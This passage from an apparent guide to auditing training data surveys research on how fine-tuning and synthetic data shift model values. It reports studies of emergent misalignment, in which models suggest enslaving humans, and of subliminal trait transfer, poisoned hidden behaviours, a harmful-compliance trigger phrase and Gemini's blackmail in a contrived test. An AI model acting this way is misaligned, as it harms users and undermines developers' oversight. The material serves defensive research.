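An auditor could have predicted most of the changes in base models from the behavior or views in the added text. Descriptions of well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices, abusive posts made the model's writing more abusive, and partisan news shifted its political views. Such predictions fail more often after post-training, which can weaken or reverse an effect. They are also unreliable for filtering, which reduced misaligned choices in one experiment but made harmful requests succeed more often in another.

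Even for added text, a label such as "positive portrayal of AI" isn't enough to predict the effect on a model. Tice and colleagues also tried midtraining on about 880 million tokens of fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The stories did much worse than the 500 million tokens of scenario documents used at the same stage, although an auditor counting favourable portrayals of AI would have expected them to do at least as well. The researchers suggest this was because the stories were mostly plot and scenery, and their low-stakes settings were too far from the dilemmas in the test. To predict the difference, an auditor would have needed to record what the AI in each text was deciding and compare that with the decisions the finished model would face.

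## Whether changing fine-tuning data changes a model's values

Fine-tuning takes far less data than pretraining, so researchers can train many models on different versions of the same dataset. They have found that training on answers that express a view usually moves a model towards that view, sometimes further than the data would suggest, but that removing such answers often changes very little.

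### Eighty answers for GPT-3

In an early demonstration, described in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on only 80 questions and answers. They first wrote down how a model should respond on eight sensitive subjects. On human appearance, for instance, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. A professional writer then answered the questions in line with these positions. According to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), the dataset was about 120 kilobytes, while GPT-3's original training data was 570 gigabytes, nearly five million times as much.

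Three people rated how well each model's answers to 40 test questions matched the positions, without knowing which model had written which answer. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the originals, and the improvement grew with model size, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion. Only six of the 40 test questions resembled a training question, so the models had generalised. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the models were drawing on similar text from pretraining. If so, the method would work less well for cultures that rarely appear in that text.

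An auditor might have underestimated this dataset's effect on a model. Seventy of the 80 questions were on general topics, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing or how validation differs from cross-validation, and an auditor counting moral statements would have found few in an answer about statistics. The data also had unplanned effects, such as changing the word the largest model most associated with Muslims from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual".

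The experiment's control group has a weakness. Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned other copies on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, which reduced toxicity less than the 80 answers did. But those passages weren't answers to questions, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to answer questions in a measured tone rather than from the positions the answers took.

OpenAI has since tried to instil good traits with reinforcement learning instead of written answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models* reports improvements on 44 of 53 evaluations.

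### Why preference training often leaves opinions alone

GPT-3 had only been pretrained. Developers now usually follow SFT with preference training or reinforcement learning, so an auditor needs to know which stage most influences a model's values. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Value Drifts* by testing models repeatedly during training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

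In one study, researchers trained four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models separately on two SFT datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers. Developers use both to teach models to follow instructions, but the models also learned a different way of handling controversy from each. Of the examples related to the study's 11 topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. The shift caused by WildChat was nearly complete after 9% of the training steps.

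Bhatia and colleagues then continued training on two popular preference datasets, hh-rlhf and UltraFeedback, using DPO, PPO and SimPO. PPO trains a separate model on the pairs to score answers, then trains the main model to write answers that score well. SimPO resembles DPO but doesn't compare the model with its earlier version. The paper concludes that preference training caused "minimal to no value drift", which is somewhat stronger than its figures support. On climate change, for example, training on UltraFeedback raised support by 20 points with PPO and 27 points with SimPO. Many of the other changes were around 10 points or less.

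The proposed explanation is that the two answers in a pair usually take the same side and differ mainly in style. Bhatia and colleagues tested this by having a language model write 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as chosen, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. When they marked the opposing answers as chosen, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO, which penalises a model for departing from its SFT version, had almost no effect in either direction, though weakening that penalty allowed more change.

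These results also suggest why preference training can affect refusal so much. Often one answer in a preference pair refuses while the other complies, and Olmo 3's values shifted considerably during DPO.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports similar evidence about SFT from much larger models. The researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On a range of safety tests, the results were close to those of the released models, which had also been through later training. The researchers don't claim that this holds for other companies' models. One commenter suggested that Google's later safety training might be ineffective, and another asked how much of the result was due to pretraining. The comparison can't settle either point, since it shows only that the later stages changed little in this case.

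### Varying the mix of opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on proportions in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They used questions from American opinion surveys to compare Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with no education beyond high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

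They used half of the questions for training, rewording each one in 25 ways, and kept the other half to test whether an opinion spread to new questions. They then made 11 versions of each training set, keeping the questions the same but increasing the share of answers that came from the first group from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2. Each followed five training paths:

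- SFT alone
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question and learns from the differences in their rewards. On the longer paths, the stages before the last used an even mix of opinions.

To measure the outcome, the researchers counted how many of a model's answers matched each group's most common answer. If n₁ answers match the first group and n₂ match the second, the agreement score is

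Agr(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where p is the first group's share of the training answers. The amplification score measures how much further the model leans than its data:

Amp(p) = Agr(p) − p, if p is above 0.5

Amp(p) = p − Agr(p), if p is below 0.5

Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic. On 100 questions, the model gives the Democratic answer to 84, the Republican answer to 14 and some other answer to 2. Its agreement score is 84/98, or about 0.86, and its amplification is 0.86 − 0.70 = 0.16, or 16 points. Positive amplification means the model is more one-sided than the data.

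The table shows the range of average amplification across the three models, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Party | +11.5 to +12.1 | −5.4 to +0.8 |
| Education | +5.5 to +14.2 | −17.7 to −11.9 |
| Religion | +11.6 to +14.1 | −4.8 to −4.2 |

These averages cover eight mixtures, from 10% to 90%, excluding the 50% mixture. A model that always sided with the majority in its data would average +25, and one that ignored the data would average −25. A score of +12 is about halfway between matching the data (0) and always siding with the majority.

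On the same scale, a score of −5 on new questions is still a large effect, because the model had moved about 80% of the way towards matching the data. For education, it moved only about 30% to 50% of the way. The difference is probably because political and religious opinions tend to come in sets, so someone's view on one question helps to predict their view on another. Answers to the new questions changed most as the first group's share rose from 30% to 70%. Beyond that range, making the dataset more extreme had little further effect.

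A model that always gives the answer it finds most likely can turn a small majority in the data into a large one in its answers. This doesn't fully explain the amplification, which remained when Liu and colleagues used the probabilities of all the options. It also remained when they mixed in general knowledge questions, trained all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, or started from models that were already assistants.

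When the researchers trained models to reason before answering, the models still leaned the same way as the data, but their rate of agreement stayed close to the proportion in the data instead of exaggerating it. The training method affected amplification more than the choice of model or topic did. Paths that ended in GRPO amplified the lean least, while SFT alone and paths that ended in DPO amplified it most. An auditor who finds that 70% of a dataset's opinionated answers lean one way therefore can't say how one-sided the model will be without knowing how the developer will train it.

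The experiment is simpler than real post-training. The models chose numbered options, and the researchers treated each group's most common answer as its opinion. The two groups' answers were distributed fairly similarly on many questions, so a model could look firmly Democratic even where the parties barely differed.

### Undoing a learned preference

Developers often start from a model that already leans one way, and they might expect balanced data to remove the lean. To test this, Liu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to produce 11 copies of Llama with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each copy further on every mixture of opinions.

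A second round of SFT worked well for copies from every starting point. Their agreement scores passed 0.5 when the new data were between 40% and 60% Democratic. With DPO, balanced data left the copies close to where they had started, and bringing a strongly Republican copy back to the middle required a clear majority of Democratic answers. On some paths that included GRPO, no mixture could bring copies from certain starting points back to the middle.

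The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model, may explain part of the difference. It was 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO and GRPO. Developers usually choose lower rates for DPO and GRPO, so the result is relevant in practice, but it may reflect how strongly the researchers applied each method more than the methods themselves.

A balanced preference dataset can leave a biased model biased. Finding that the dataset favours neither side shows only that it adds no new bias, so an auditor should also test the model before the developer trains it on the data.

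Two models with the same test score can respond quite differently to later prompts or training, depending on their earlier training. Liu and colleagues compared Llama models that had ended up leaning Democratic after two stages of training. They told the models to ignore earlier instructions and give the Republican answer. Models that had been neutral after the first stage switched 39% of their Democratic answers, compared with 14% for models that had leaned Democratic throughout and 2% for models that had started out Republican. After the researchers partly reversed the weight changes from the final stage, the formerly Republican models switched 59% of their Democratic answers and the consistently Democratic ones only 1%.

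### Passing on opinions through unrelated tasks

Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one, a technique called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether this could pass on political, educational or religious leanings when the answers had nothing to do with opinions. They used pairs of Llama models with opposite leanings as the teachers, the models that write the answers. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from one of three sets, which covered common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. The researchers then trained three smaller models on the answers.

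The smaller models came to lean the same way as their teachers. The effect appeared with all three sets of questions, including the mathematics problems, for which the teachers wrote full answers. It extended to opinion questions that the teachers had never trained on. It was weakest for the smallest Qwen3 model.

This resembles subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from data that has no visible connection to them. A judge using a political codebook would label all of those mathematics answers neutral, so an auditor should also record which model wrote them and test that model's opinions.

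### Removing the examples that seem responsible

If a few examples taught a model an unwanted habit, a developer should be able to remove them, retrain, and get rid of the habit. In 2026, Rosser and Lee tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, starting from the model as it stood after midtraining. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the SFT data for Olmo 3's reasoning model. They then chose seven behaviours that had become more common:

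- using bold type
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

Rosser and Lee ranked all the documents by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour, using four kinds of method. The first two were a language-model judge and a probe trained on the model's activations. The third looked for documents whose activations had changed during training in the same direction as the behaviour. The fourth was a gradient method, which estimates how each document's effect on the weights changed the model's answers. For each ranking, they removed the top 10% or 25% of documents, retrained the model and compared it with one retrained after removing the same number at random.

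Filtering clearly reduced only refusal. For most behaviours, the rankings did little or no better than chance. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% that ranked highest for that behaviour didn't make the model use them any less. The probe's apparent success with ethical frameworks probably came from retraining that failed to turn the model into an assistant, since that model also scored like the midtrained one on every other behaviour.

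After fine-tuning on coding problems alone, the model showed every behaviour except refusal, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. After fine-tuning on those problems plus the documents that ranked highest for refusal, it showed refusal too.

The liberal lean is the most important of these results for a value audit. Rosser and Lee's results suggest that Olmo 3 could well lean liberal even if its SFT data contained nothing political. When Ceron and colleagues examined the SFT data for OLMo 2, their judge marked 12 times as many documents left-leaning as right-leaning. If an auditor found a similar imbalance in Olmo 3's data, removing the left-leaning documents might not remove the model's lean.

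### Two cases in which filtering worked

Rosser and Lee also tested whether their ranking methods could find a planted cause of misalignment. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on all 12,000 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
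|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Gradient method | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation changes | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The methods can therefore find a group of examples responsible for misaligned answers when one exists. But the number of bad examples removed doesn't fully predict how the trained model behaves. The activation method left more risky examples in the data than the gradient method did, yet the model trained on what remained gave half as many misaligned answers. This test was also much easier than the first, because half of the data was harmful and the methods could remove exactly that many examples.

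Goodfire found a more natural case in the preference data for OLMo 2. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request, but it complied 95% of the time if the user added "no more than 50 words". The researchers used 150 requests of this kind to find a direction for the behaviour in the model's activations, then ranked the preference pairs by how closely they matched that direction. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer typically complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused.

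Removing the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful answers by 63%. Keeping those pairs but swapping their chosen and rejected labels reduced harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics performance. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Scoring the whole dataset with the finished probe cost about $30, compared with $500 for a language-model judge and $320 for a gradient method. Both alternatives did worse than the probe at this scale, but they did better when the researchers removed only a few thousand pairs.

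Removing all pairs that involved any of four answer-writing models worked best, with a reduction of 84%. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because twenty models wrote the answers, and removing four would discard more than a third of the pairs if they all contributed equally. The 84% was also the best result from four ways of choosing which models to remove.

Goodfire's method can't replace an audit before training, because the researchers found the behaviour by comparing the model before and after DPO. But the experiment shows that part of a preference dataset can cause a specific change, and editing that part can undo most of the change.

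### Why filtering fails in some cases

One likely reason for the difference is how widely each behaviour's cause was spread through the training data. Goodfire's behaviour and the financial advice each came largely from an identifiable group of examples. Refusal in Olmo 3 seems to be similar, since coding data alone didn't produce it. Presenting both sides of an issue may be a weak tendency in thousands of ordinary answers, in which case removing the 2,500 clearest examples would leave most of what teaches it in the data.

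Rosser and Lee favour another possible explanation, that the model had already learned the behaviours before SFT. Olmo 3's midtraining data included instruction data that the developers later reused for SFT, so almost any further training might lead the model to act as an assistant, with the usual opinions and mannerisms. To test this, Rosser and Lee started the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay", as its reasoning often began that way. They also tried counting only the model's usable answers. These checks moved most behaviours towards the fine-tuned model's levels and closed the whole gap for some. A clear gap remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal, and starting with "Okay" didn't increase refusal at all.

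A commenter on the study pointed out that Olmo's midtraining and SFT data overlap. One of the researchers replied that this was why they repeated some tests on a version of the model without midtraining. In those tests, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, but still had less effect than they expected.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* gives evidence for a related explanation, that the examples left after filtering can still give a model the trait a developer tried to remove. The paper describes two odd traits in Gemini, which often doubted that the year was really 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini model on 10,000 of Olmo's SFT prompts, varying only which models wrote the answers. Both traits appeared when a finished Gemini model wrote them, but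 largely disappeared with the original answers, which came from other developers' models.

They then narrowed the search to 734 prompts for which one of the answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with the other models' answers removed the confusion about the year, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and 540 prompts that led to role-play. Dropping prompts leaves the model to generalise from everything else Gemini wrote, without showing it a different way to behave as replacement answers do. This fits Goodfire's finding that swapping labels worked better than removing pairs. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended much less on which model had written the answers, so replacing them won't always work.

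The small scale of Rosser and Lee's experiment is a further reason for caution. They trained only a small set of added weights, and the resulting model gave usable assistant answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3 model. So many poor answers make a modest change in behaviour harder to detect. Some of the failures might also disappear in a full training run.

Readers raised other objections online. One thought the title mildly misleading but welcomed experimental support for what practitioners already suspected. A researcher on the project agreed that the work provides no evidence about pretraining. Another reader questioned the test in which Rosser and Lee removed bold markers from the training data and found that the model used bold just as often. The reader quickly tried the test themselves, and the results suggested that removing bold from the right examples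 did help. In this attempt, the model used bold in 69% of answers before any fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original study. The reader warned that the attempt might differ from the original in subtle ways and asked the researchers to release their code.

People also disagreed about whether careful reading could ever find the cause. One commenter had worked on a similar case, in which a model picked up a liking for Catholicism even after researchers removed every example that seemed to encourage it. The commenter suspected that the features responsible were spread through the text in ways that people can't interpret. One of the researchers thought it more likely that each document favoured Catholicism very slightly, and that an expert on the religion would notice. A better codebook might solve the problem, but only if the researcher is right.

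An auditor can check for one of these causes before recommending that a developer filter the data. Suppose a set of example answers leans liberal on welfare. Before SFT, the auditor can prompt the model to answer the same questions as an assistant. If its answers already lean the same way, removing the liberal answers from the data will probably have little effect, and the developer would do better to replace them.

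## What reading the data cannot reveal

A better codebook can't solve every problem of this kind. Researchers have built datasets that would pass an audit for normative content but still change a model's values. Sometimes a reader could find the cause by checking for something else, such as security flaws in code. In other cases, even someone who knew how the model would change couldn't find the cause by reading the data.

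### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's code had security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on the study, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a set of questions that had nothing to do with code, about one in five of its answers was misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. In reply to a request for philosophical thoughts, for example, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans.

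The experiment had two controls, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests again. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests to give a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests, although *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the second still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the main dataset. The main dataset and the second control contained identical answers, so an auditor who labelled only the answers would have given both datasets the same score. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request explains the insecure code without assuming that the assistant is malicious.

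Wrong advice has a similar effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. Each dataset caused more misalignment than insecure code did, while correct answers caused none. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, although annotators are more likely to miss them. Ordinary human mistakes may be less dangerous, since text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model became slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned before the training.

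An auditor could catch many of these examples by adding labels for accuracy and security. Activation methods can also detect part of the effect of buggy code before training. But the same content can have different effects in different formats. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% when the same material was presented as code instead of advice.

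Li and colleagues also dispute a popular explanation, that the model takes on an evil character. The OpenAI researchers behind the wrong-advice experiment had found a "toxic persona" feature active in every misaligned model they examined. Li and colleagues argue instead that the effect depends on how similar a question is to the training data. Using the untrained model's activations, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt. Closer prompts tended to get worse answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best-performing layer, but many other layers showed the same pattern. When they gave a model an evil character through a prompt instead of training, its answers did not show this pattern, and they take this as evidence against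 the popular explanation. The two explanations may still be partly compatible, since training could teach a model to act out a character mainly in familiar settings. Before training, an auditor can use these distances to pick out the questions most likely to reveal a problem.

### Good answers that teach a bad habit

Insecure code and wrong advice are faulty, but the answers used in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) were right for the questions they addressed. The answers in one dataset advised researchers to keep and share their data so that others could check their work. Those in another recommended choosing farm animals by sex, which is normal in breeding. Each dataset had about 1,000 examples, and the researchers removed the few that a language-model judge considered misaligned.

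Four small models were trained on each dataset and then asked about situations in which the habit learned from it would be wrong, such as what an app should do with its users' personal data. Misaligned answers about privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%, and those about equality between men and women rose from at most 3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Three general alignment tests showed no substantial increase. In the privacy experiment, mixing in general safety data didn't reliably help, even at four times the amount of the original data, but adding good answers to the kind of question that had gone wrong did.

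Ordinary datasets probably have weaker effects. The language model that wrote the training examples also wrote matching test questions with similar wording, and rewording the questions reduced the misalignment without eliminating it. Still, the experiment suggests that a codebook could include the question "Where would this advice be wrong?" Advising a warehouse manager to photograph unfamiliar vehicles at the gate is sensible, but a model trained on thousands of such answers might also recommend photographing people queuing outside a shelter.

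Someone can also produce misleading data on purpose. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data written to pass a safety screen can still misalign a model.

### Traits passed through numbers

Subliminal learning leaves a reader even less to find. In the basic experiment, by Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025), researchers take four steps:

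1. They tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. They have the teacher continue lists of random numbers, and discard any output that isn't a correctly formatted list.
3. They fine-tune a student, usually a fresh copy of the same model, on the lists without showing it the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a student trained on numbers from a teacher that had no such instruction.

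According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), GPT-4.1 students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. Numbers from a misaligned teacher made students misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

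Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared starting point matters. In simplified form, suppose that teacher and student start with the same parameters, and one small training step changes the teacher's parameters by Δ. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is

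Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore can't go against the teacher's, whether the input concerns owls or numbers. If the teacher's step increased its preference for owls, the student's step will increase the student's preference too or leave it unchanged. The argument fails if the two models start with different parameters, because the student's J then has no particular relation to the teacher's Δ.

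The theorem covers a student that takes one tiny training step and a teacher that was changed by training. In the owl experiment, the student took many steps on sampled text, and an instruction changed the teacher's behaviour. The strength of the effect in practice therefore has to be measured by experiment, and the results vary a great deal.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment with three small models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen model named him in 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Preferences for politicians generally transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. But a Ministral model showed almost no effect, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's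 favourite animal. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. Its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing, so an annotator would have little chance of telling them apart.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning occurs under narrower conditions. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their tests on open models, the strength of the effect depended on how many weights were added, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt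 used in training and 12.9% of the time with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

These limits make subliminal learning less of a threat to a developer who trains all of a model's weights, but many developers use LoRA, and the GPT-4.1 results came from a commercial service that doesn't disclose its method. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight tasks besides numbers, though in one of them, summarising, a preference for whales transferred almost completely and one for giraffes not at all. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), two of five traits transferred strongly through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Liu and colleagues found that political leanings can also transfer through mathematics answers.

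### Recording how the data were made

Anyone who read the instruction to love owls would know what to test for, while 10,000 lists of numbers give no hint. For each batch of synthetic data, an auditor should therefore record:

- the name and version of the model that wrote it, and the base model it came from
- the system prompt and the requests
- the rules for discarding outputs, and how many outputs they removed

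Testing the values of the model that wrote the data matters most if that model shares a base model with the one the developer plans to train.

Training a model on data written by a different model isn't always safer than training it on its own. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt asking for wrong answers. When they tested it with the same prompt, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if Qwen3-32B had written the training data, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had. An auditor can use a record of which model wrote the data to decide what to check, but still has to check it. Such records are also rarely available for web pages, whose authors seldom say whether a model wrote them.

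### Comparing a trial model with the forecast

The most direct check is to train a trial model on the data and test it. The auditor should write down the audit's forecast first, since almost any result can seem predictable afterwards. Forecasts based on reading alone are often poor. When Chen asked leading language models directly which failures a dataset would cause, their AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. A more structured method reached 0.80. It combined an AI's reading of the dataset with how often each failure had followed other training runs and how prone the model already was to that failure.

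A trial needs a control trained on ordinary data, a rule for what counts as a change, and repeated runs. Chen counted an increase as a failure only if it was statistically significant and larger than the changes that harmless data caused in the same model. *Open problems in emergent misalignment* recommends training at least a couple of models for every setup, because the amount of misalignment varies between runs that differ only in their random seed.

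Suppose an audit of synthetic customer-service answers predicts no change in how a model talks about poor people. The auditor trains three copies of the model on these answers and three on similar answers from another source. Approval of shaming poor people rises from 2% to 14% in the first group and from 2% to 3% in the second. If the copies within each group give similar results, the 11-point gap means the audit missed something. The auditor can check the records of how the data were made, then train new copies on different parts of the dataset to narrow down the source. That search may fail if the parts have an effect only in combination. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that poisoned examples with little or no effect alone can create a hidden behaviour when mixed with clean ones.

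The trial model can sometimes be small. Tennant, Timm and colleagues found severe misalignment in smaller open models after narrow fine-tuning (*Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*). But tests on small models can produce false alarms. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a 4-billion-parameter model that scored as misaligned after training on several ordinary, harmless datasets. After reading the model's answers, the researchers concluded that the usual scoring method overcounts misalignment. An auditor should read a sample of the answers before raising an alarm.

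### What a trial can miss

A model can pass a standard test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixes of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when a model trained on only 20% insecure code was told to format its answers as Python code, 22.3% of them were misaligned. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

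In the original control dataset, users requested insecure code for a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 models trained on it still looked fine on the standard questions, but when Dubiński and colleagues added to the questions that the answer was for a class and a legitimate purpose, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o was much less affected, at 0.3%. The legitimate purpose in the training data had therefore confined the problem in GPT-4.1 to certain prompts without removing it.

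An auditor can reduce this risk by writing some test questions that match the format and subjects of each main source in the dataset. Collecting more answers also helps, because misaligned ones can be rare. After GPT-4o had trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time in the Python format. At that rate, a test with 100 answers has about a 66% chance of finding none.

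The test also has to cover more than the trait the auditor suspects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can pick up the teacher's traits and related ones, so an auditor who asks only about owls could miss a change in attitudes to other birds.

A trial run that uses less compute may also differ from the full run in ways that hide an effect. A trial model with a different base model, LoRA size or system prompt may not pick up a trait that the final model would. Later training can also change the outcome, as it did for the model Tice and colleagues trained on stories of misaligned AI, so a trial that stops after one stage tests only that stage.

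## Removing, reweighting, adding or labelling documents

If an audit finds many documents like the shelter comment, and a trial model picks up their attitude, the developer can leave the data alone, remove the documents, change how often they appear in training, add documents that take another view, tag the original documents, or rewrite them. Every option except leaving the data alone can also alter parts of the dataset that nobody meant to change.

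### Leaving the data alone

Leaving the data unchanged takes no work and has no side effects. It makes sense when the audit's finding may be a labelling error, or when the model already has the trait and the new data would add little to it. Removing suspect fine-tuning examples often changes a model very little, so the effort of filtering may achieve little.

*Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that a developer could adapt. It takes a model trained on the uncurated data and compares its loss (how badly it predicts text) on that data with its loss on a target set of texts that represent what the model should do well. When the two losses differed appreciably, curation brought lasting gains. When they were nearly equal, the gains tended to shrink as training went on, because curation mostly helped the model learn the same things sooner.

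The researchers were interested in performance, but a target set could also consist of replies that treat people in the shelter queue with respect. Replies also differ from web pages in style, which affects the loss, so the developer should compare the respectful replies with disrespectful ones written in the same style. If the finished model still shows the trait more than a control does after post-training, leaving the data alone was a mistake.

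### Removing documents

Removal suits content that a developer never wants a model to produce. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, which describes how the company filtered an image generator's training data, also justifies removal on the grounds that teaching a model something new later is much easier than making it forget. OpenAI therefore set its filters to catch nearly all sexual and violent images and accepted many false positives. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule.

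Text filters involve the same trade-off. The classifier in the earlier example marked 135 of 1,000 comments as approving of shaming poor people, but only 40 of them did. Removing all 135 would cut the share of approving comments from 5% to 1.2% (10 of the remaining 865), but also discard 95 harmless comments. If most of those came from one group of writers, the dataset may lose a large part of what that group wrote. Removal has failed if the trained model keeps the trait or becomes worse at understanding the people whose text was removed.

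OpenAI looked for such losses by counting words in the image captions. Filtering had made "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. The company also trained one copy of GLIDE, an earlier image model, on unfiltered data and another on filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected that filtering affected women more because the original data showed them in sexualised contexts more often than men and because the classifiers were biased.

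Counting single words can understate this kind of change. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, women's share would have fallen only from 50% to 47.8%, which seems too small a drop to remove women from pictures of chief executives. The filters may have removed women from some settings much more than from others, so an auditor should also count combinations, such as "woman" with "office".

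### Text by and about minorities

The best-known example in text is C4, a dataset built from an April 2019 web crawl. Its developers dropped every page that contained any word on a blocklist originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the dataset with and without this filter. The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, presumably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word. Only 31% of the removed documents belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

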